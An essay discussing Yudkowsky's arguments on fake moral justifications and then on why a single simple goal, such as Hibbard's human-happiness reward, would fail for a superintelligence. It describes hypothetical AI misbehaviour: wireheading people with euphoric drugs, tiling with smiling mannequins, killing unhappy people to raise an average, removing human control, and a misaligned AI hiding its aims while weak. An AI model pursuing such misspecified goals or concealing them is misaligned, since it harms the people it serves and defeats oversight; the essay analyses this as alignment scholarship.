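This debate is mostly about whether people are less kind than they appear, but Yudkowsky suspected that the man who preached selfishness was kinder than he appeared. There is some evidence that people hide generous motives behind selfish ones. In *Committing Altruism under the Cloak of Self-Interest*, Holmes, Miller and Lerner (2002) asked people to give money to a good cause and offered some of them a candle in return. The offer increased contributions mainly when the need was serious.

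If people had only wanted a candle, it shouldn't have mattered how badly anyone needed the money, and if they had been comfortable giving openly, they wouldn't have needed the candle. The researchers concluded that the purchase was an "exchange fiction", which let people act on their compassion without having to think of themselves as do-gooders. An egoist could still say that the buyers ultimately wanted to relieve their own guilt, but the study supports Yudkowsky's narrower point that self-interest can be a fake justification.

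### If God withdrew the threat

In the experiment by Batson's colleagues, believers might have helped Janet in secret because they thought God would punish them otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this possibility and notes that nobody has systematically tested it. In *Fake Morality*, Yudkowsky discusses a broader claim, made by some religious fundamentalists, that without the fear of hell and the hope of heaven, nothing would stop people from murdering each other.

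Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose that Omega, an imaginary being of great power, credibly threatens to kill them if they enter a bathroom between 7 and 10 in the morning. If Omega then withdrew the threat, they would be relieved, not terrified that nothing now kept them from going to the bathroom. So if believers are horrified at the thought of God no longer punishing murder, they must object to murder for some reason besides the punishment. Otherwise the news would trouble them no more than hearing that God had stopped punishing sneezing. Fundamentalists also don't ask what would stop people from eating pork, although the argument should work equally well for pork if divine punishment were the only thing wrong with eating it or with murder.

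Yudkowsky offers this as some comfort to religious readers who may one day lose their faith. They can simply not do the things they are afraid God might not punish. He suspects that their worry about such acts going unpunished has guided them all along.

A commenter on *Fake Morality* noticed a gap in its argument. Even a believer with no moral feelings would have good reason to want God's threat against murder to stay in place, because a neighbour who no longer feared punishment might murder them. This also explains the contrast with using the bathroom, sneezing and eating pork, which don't endanger the neighbours.

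A small change to the example deals with this. If God lifted the threat of punishment from only one believer, and that believer were purely selfish, they should now be as relieved as Omega's victims. A believer who is still horrified that they might do something terrible has an aversion to murder that doesn't come from fear of hell or of the neighbours.

Even then, knowing what is right is different from doing it. Another commenter suggested that many believers who use the argument already know what is right, and are asking who, if not a divine judge, will help them resist temptation. Some researchers similarly argue that belief in a watchful, punishing God helped small bands grow into large states. Their theory is controversial, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't count against it, since people can hate murder and still commit fewer murders when they think somebody is watching.

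### God as the ground of morality

A religious philosopher who commented as Selfreferencing had a different complaint, that most religious philosophers don't think reward and punishment are the main reasons to obey God. They see communion with God as the purpose of human life, and many think people can work out moral rules by natural reason. Believers may also fear that their moral views would change without God. They would still think murder was wrong, but might stop caring about the sacred or about traditional sexual morality. This weakens the contrast with pork, since some believers do worry about losing rules that an outsider would find no more compelling than a ban on pork.

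Yudkowsky replied that this was why he had specified "religious fundamentalists", and that it was unfair to call the argument a caricature when sincerely religious people use it. He was right that they do, and other commenters had met people who did. But he had also told his religious readers that they were probably following their own moral compass, and Selfreferencing, who also identified as a fundamentalist, reasonably took this personally.

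Divine command theory is the view that acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to most versions, because they are about what makes murder wrong, not why people dislike it. People could hate murder for its own sake even if God's command made it wrong, just as someone can want water without knowing that it contains hydrogen. They might even hate murder because God made them that way, as several commenters believed. The argument works only against a version which adds that people have no reason to avoid wrongdoing except reward and punishment.

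The versions that escape still face an older problem. Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, imagines God ordering the painful sacrifice of randomly chosen ten-year-olds every year. On the simplest divine command theory, people would be obliged to obey. Some defenders accept this. Others say that a perfectly good God could never give such an order, but then they need an account of God's goodness that doesn't depend on God's commands. Morriston argues that if God is good because of qualities such as compassion and justice, those qualities would make a person good even if there were no God.

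Robert Adams offers a version in which an act is wrong if it violates the commands of a *loving* God. A cruel God's orders would have no authority, so nobody would have to sacrifice the children. But sacrificing them wouldn't be wrong either, because no loving God would exist to forbid it. Adams says that if God doesn't exist, his theory is false and cruelty is still wrong. He is evidently more certain that cruelty is wrong than that his theory is true, and Yudkowsky suspects something similar of believers in general.

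### Whose opinions does God hold?

Kant thought that when Abraham heard a voice telling him to kill his son, he should have answered that he was sure the killing would be wrong but not at all sure the voice was God's. A believer who reasons like this uses their own moral judgement to decide what God has commanded. In *Believers' Estimates of God's Beliefs Are More Egocentric than Estimates of Other People's Beliefs* (2009), Epley, Converse and colleagues looked for something similar in ordinary believers.

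In surveys about issues such as abortion, people's own opinions matched the opinions they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people. They could have been taking their opinions from God, so the researchers also tried changing people's minds. In one experiment they gave participants arguments about affirmative action, and in another they had them deliver speeches for or against the death penalty. When participants' own views shifted, their estimates of God's views shifted too, and did so more consistently than their estimates of other people's views. In a brain-scanning study, the activity when participants thought about their own beliefs was also more like the activity when they thought about God's beliefs than when they thought about another person's.

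This supports Yudkowsky's remark to the selfish man that religious people find a religious reason for whatever they already want to do. But a consistent believer should show some of this effect. If I become convinced that the death penalty is wrong, and I think God is never mistaken, I have to conclude that God thinks so too, though I needn't conclude that my neighbour does. Still, a believer whose idea of God's opinion changes after giving a speech can't use that idea to check whether the speech was any good. The studies also dealt with disputed political questions, and a believer's view of what God thinks about murder may be much harder to change.

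### Two philosophers

Yudkowsky ends "Fake Morality" with two imaginary philosophers. The first recommends selfishness, because people who set out to improve society meddle in their neighbours' affairs and make everyone unhappy. This philosopher also recommends taking the best-paid job, since the market pays most for the work that benefits society most. The second recommends altruism, because life is like a game played repeatedly with the same people, in which the best strategy is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. The second philosopher adds that nobody likes a jerk and that people who contribute to society are happier.

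Judging only by their arguments, the advocate of selfishness cares only about what is good for society, and the advocate of altruism cares only about personal gain. Yudkowsky asks which one is really the altruist and answers, "Whichever one actually holds open doors for little old ladies."

Their choice of arguments is less revealing than it looks, because people often use arguments they expect to persuade the listener. A devoted altruist trying to get money out of a miser might say that giving makes people happy. Holding doors isn't a very good test either, since it takes little effort and other people can see it. A better test is a case where the philosopher's stated reason no longer supports the recommendation. The argument from cooperation gives you no reason to rescue a drowning stranger who can never return the favor when nobody is watching, even if you would only get a sleeve wet,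 so an advocate of altruism who cared only about personal gain would walk on. Similarly, an advocate of selfishness who cared about society would take a pay cut to do a useful job that the market had clearly undervalued. Yudkowsky later finds the same reversal in people who recommend one grand principle and defend it by pointing to the other good things it would bring about.

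## The claim that one simple goal would be enough for a superintelligence

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky partly blames himself for the proposals he is attacking. When he first wrote about "Friendly AI", AI that would be good for people, he called the outcome it steers towards its "supergoal". By "super" he meant "parent", because the smaller goals serve it. If a shopper looks for the car keys in order to drive to the shop and buy chocolate, chocolate is the supergoal. Some readers thought he meant the greatest goal imaginable, one that overrides all others and from which all ethics follows, and went looking for it. Yudkowsky thinks they entered a "happy death spiral", in which each good thing people believe about an idea makes them more willing to believe the next.

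### Complexity and mothers' love

Yudkowsky's example is someone who wants a superintelligence to maximize "complexity". When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, this person replies that the AI would see how complicated the relationship is and encourage mothers to love their children.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI really searching for complexity would go on to check whether anything was more complex than families. He also considers this reply a fake justification, because the advocate hasn't searched neutrally for the most complex thing.

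The advocate doesn't say how to measure complexity, and under one standard measure the search could end very badly. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print it. Random noise is about as complex as anything of its size can be, so an AI maximizing this measure would have no reason to prefer families to noise.

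The other fault is that the advocate defends complexity by promising that it will preserve love, which suggests that the advocate values love itself. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it adds complexity, and that we should stop valuing it if it became simpler. The advocate resembles the philosopher who recommended selfishness for the good of society. Yudkowsky explains that people argue this way because it is more persuasive, just as you will sell more bananas by saying that they lead to better sex than by telling people to want sex only when it leads to bananas.

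Yudkowsky applies the same test to anyone who claims that only one great principle matters. They have to show that familiar goods are good only when they serve the principle, not just that the principle would produce them.

This is a little unfair to moral philosophers. A physicist can defend a new theory of gravity by showing that it predicts the tides, without thinking that tides cause gravity. Likewise, a utilitarian can defend utilitarianism by pointing out that it implies that slavery is wrong, since people are surer of that than of any theory. The utilitarian can still believe that slavery is wrong only because of the misery it causes. A better test is a case where the principle and the familiar good conflict, as with the philosophers who recommended selfishness and altruism. An advocate of complexity who would keep mothers' love even if static were more complex has at least one other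 value.

### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a more serious proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He suggested that simple machines should first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. He warned against reducing people's happiness to a single number such as an average. If four people have happiness scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1, the average is 7, and an AI could raise it to 9 by killing the unhappy one. He thought the machines should instead value each person, as a mother values each of her children.

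Yudkowsky debated the idea with Hibbard on a mailing list. In December 2002 he asked what would happen if someone had goals beyond happiness, and Hibbard replied that achieving goals makes people happy. But an AI that cared only about happiness might provide it without the achievement, like the pill that gives a scientist the joy of discovery without the discovery.

In May 2003, in an email thread called "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", Hibbard drafted a law requiring any sufficiently powerful learning machine to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy this goal. He argued that the AI would seem to work until it became powerful enough to replace people.

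Hibbard answered that an intelligent AI would learn to equate happiness with things like a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and would try to promote people's happiness in the long term. Earlier that month, Hibbard had compared this to how a baby first values its mother's warmth, milk and smiles and gradually comes to value much more about her.

Hibbard partly passes Yudkowsky's test. He says that the AI will promote families and friends because they make people happy, not that happiness matters because it leads to families and friends. But like the advocate of complexity, he stops searching too soon for the best way to achieve his chosen goal. The reference site Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes the same point about freedom. Freedom may make people happy, but an AI that cared only about happiness would do better with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness.

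Hibbard's own example also suggests that he values more than the signals of happiness. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, which he called a simple value, and that he would never think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. A recording would supply the sound, so he must care about her as well. He could reply that learning had enriched his original value, as it does for the baby, but he would still have to explain why an AI's learning would enrich its values in the same direction.

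In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why one simple goal might not be enough for a superintelligence, using a story that he admits may be untrue. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks with 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then classified 100 new photos correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. An AI trained on human smiles could similarly learn a concept that also covers molecular smiley faces, which were not in its training data.

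Hibbard had objected that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine whether to classify them together. For example, anyone can tell the *Mona Lisa* from a living woman and still say that both are smiling.

By 2006 Hibbard no longer wanted the AI to have a fixed way of recognizing happiness. He wanted it to keep learning from people, though its basic value was still long-term human happiness. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he conceded that his 2001 proposal might cause an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. He now thought that nobody could adequately describe human values with rules, and that an AI should learn them statistically. In one version of his new design, the AI uses a model of each person to score possible futures from 0 to 1, then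 averages the scores. The models use people's present values, so the AI can't get a better score by changing what future people want. This is no longer a simple goal of happiness, because a person's scores can also depend on freedom, friendship or anything else they value.

### The evolutionary case for many values

None of this shows how many values people have. The friend who bought the jewelled laptop gave a fake reason, but had only one real reason, an attraction to shiny things. Someone could give a hundred false reasons for their choices and have the same hidden motive for every choice. Yudkowsky's case that people have many values therefore depends much more on evolution than on catching people in excuses.

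Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, but animals don't have to want copies of their genes. Ancestors who liked sweet fruit, desired sex and loved their children tended to leave more descendants, even if they never thought about it. A mother doesn't need to work out that loving her daughter serves some further purpose. We inherited these desires separately, and they can persist when they no longer help us reproduce, which is why people can want sex and use contraception. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". He complains that people who haven't studied the subject think he is claiming that humans try to maximize their genetic fitness, which is the opposite of what he means.

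A hedonist could accept nearly all of this. Evolution might have attached pleasure to sugar, sex and children, and left us wanting only the pleasure. Hibbard seems to have had a similar view, since he thought all our moral systems grew out of the emotions that reward and punish us. The evolutionary argument can't rule this out without the experiments on wanting and liking, such as the one in which rats wanted intensely salty water although they had never enjoyed it.

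People who say that human values are complex may mean that we have many values, that none of them derives from another, or that a full description of them is long. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. The shopper wants several things, but only for the sake of chocolate. A robot could have five goals, none derived from another, and still need only a few lines of code to describe them. A single goal can also need a very long description. "Human happiness" is only two words, but a program that recognized it reliably in any possible situation might be enormous. A monist can therefore agree that our values have a long description and still say that we have only one value.

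The evolutionary argument gives the best support to the claim that we have many separate drives. It also gives some reason to expect that describing them would take a long time, because natural selection didn't favor drives for being simple to describe, but it doesn't show how long the description would be. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. This is a rough upper limit on the information in the values we inherit, though people learn other values from their upbringing. Arbital makes the modest claim that a standard philosophical list of goods won't fit on a page of Python code. Yudkowsky compares reducing morality to a simple utility function with compressing a large computer file to 10 bits. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 files, so the comparison is apt if our values are anything like a large file, but it doesn't show that they are.

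### Leaving one value out

Yudkowsky warns that a superintelligence with all our values except one could bring about a fate worse than death. His example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from harm so thoroughly that nobody can do anything for themselves. The robots value almost everything people want for themselves except control over their own lives.

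The harm done by leaving a value out of an AI's goal depends on how our values combine. Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort to divide between comfort, *C*, and freedom, *F*. If the value of a life is *C* × *F*, the best division produces 5 × 5 = 25, while an AI whose goal includes only comfort spends all 10 units on it and produces 10 × 0 = 0. If the value is *C* + *F*, the same AI produces 10 + 0 = 10, which is as good as any other division. Williamson's story is frightening because comfort seems to lose much of its value without freedom, though this may not be true of every pair of values.

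The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the more general argument that a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. A wrong goal can match the right one in familiar situations, but a powerful AI searches a much larger range of possibilities, including many where the two differ. Carlsmith says this isn't an airtight argument that every goal has to be exactly right. It may also prove too much. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, and Yudkowsky thinks either future would be nearly worthless. If small differences in values are always disastrous, giving some humans complete power over the future may be just as dangerous as giving it to an AI with a slightly wrong goal.

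Even someone with many values might want a superintelligence to do mostly one thing. Wei Dai (2010), in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, imagines an alien with every ordinary human value and one more, a much stronger desire to fill the universe with matter that feels intense pleasure. While the alien cannot do this, it behaves much like a human, but given a superintelligence, it would create a very simple universe. Dai suspects that humans may be somewhat similar, because most of our desires are easy to satisfy and only a few would keep growing if we had a galaxy's worth of resources.

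Suppose friendship and adventure together can never add more than 1,000 points to the future, but pleasure adds a point for every star, and there are a billion stars. An AI that pursued only pleasure would lose about a millionth of the possible total. Dai points out that this depends on adding the values together. If pleasure without friendship were worth nothing, the AI would lose everything. He also doesn't claim to know which of our values keep growing. His argument doesn't show that any particular simple goal is safe, but it shows that a long list of values doesn't have to produce an equally varied future.

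### Should a moral theory match our values?

Yudkowsky says that human morality is known to be complex, as a matter of *description*. But many defenders of simple principles think that some of what people value is a mistake, and they are not trying to describe human values as they are. One reader of *Fake Utility Functions* recommended trying to compress your morality into as few explicit values as possible, then looking at where the short version differs from what you really think. This reader often found that the original morality needed to change.

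A commenter on Dai's post argued that simple values fit well with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever people think of them. If such truths exist, they needn't include every value that evolution happened to give us. In a survey the commenter cited, 56% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 28% towards anti-realism, although another commenter found a much smaller gap among specialists in the subject. Realism doesn't imply that these truths are simple or that anyone has found them.

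A simple principle can also turn out to be several principles. "Maximize happiness" doesn't specify whether to maximize the total or the average. As Eckersley explains, maximizing the total can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, very happy one. Maximizing the average can make adding a few horribly tortured people better than adding many people who are almost as happy as everyone else. A person who rejects both results is using some value besides happiness. Someone who accepts one of them may be consistent, but should be very sure of the theory before giving it to a superintelligence.

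### Knowing and caring

Programmers might not have to write out human values. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky defines the concept for an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans any further. If the AI can study people, a short instruction to find out what they want and do it might be enough, because the long description of their values is already in their heads.

Yudkowsky's own plan from 2004 was of this kind. He imagined a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. A helpful AI would recognize that Fred wants the diamond. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could work out in the same way what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. The instruction sounds short, but programmers would still have to specify how to work out what people would want.

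In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models such as GPT-4 already understood human values well, and that this was evidence that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to care.

Yudkowsky's earlier writing gives some support to both men. In *Magical Categories*, he wrote that the real problem was "one of communication", because no set of training examples could fully define the boundaries of a concept like "good". Language models have learned a great deal about such concepts without anyone spelling out their boundaries, which counts in Barnett's favour. But Yudkowsky was writing about how to put the right concept into an AI's goals, and a model can describe a concept accurately without having it as a goal.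 Current models can explain why a galaxy of tiny smiling mannequins would be terrible for humanity, but an AI that wanted the mannequins could give the same explanation while it was still too weak to build them.
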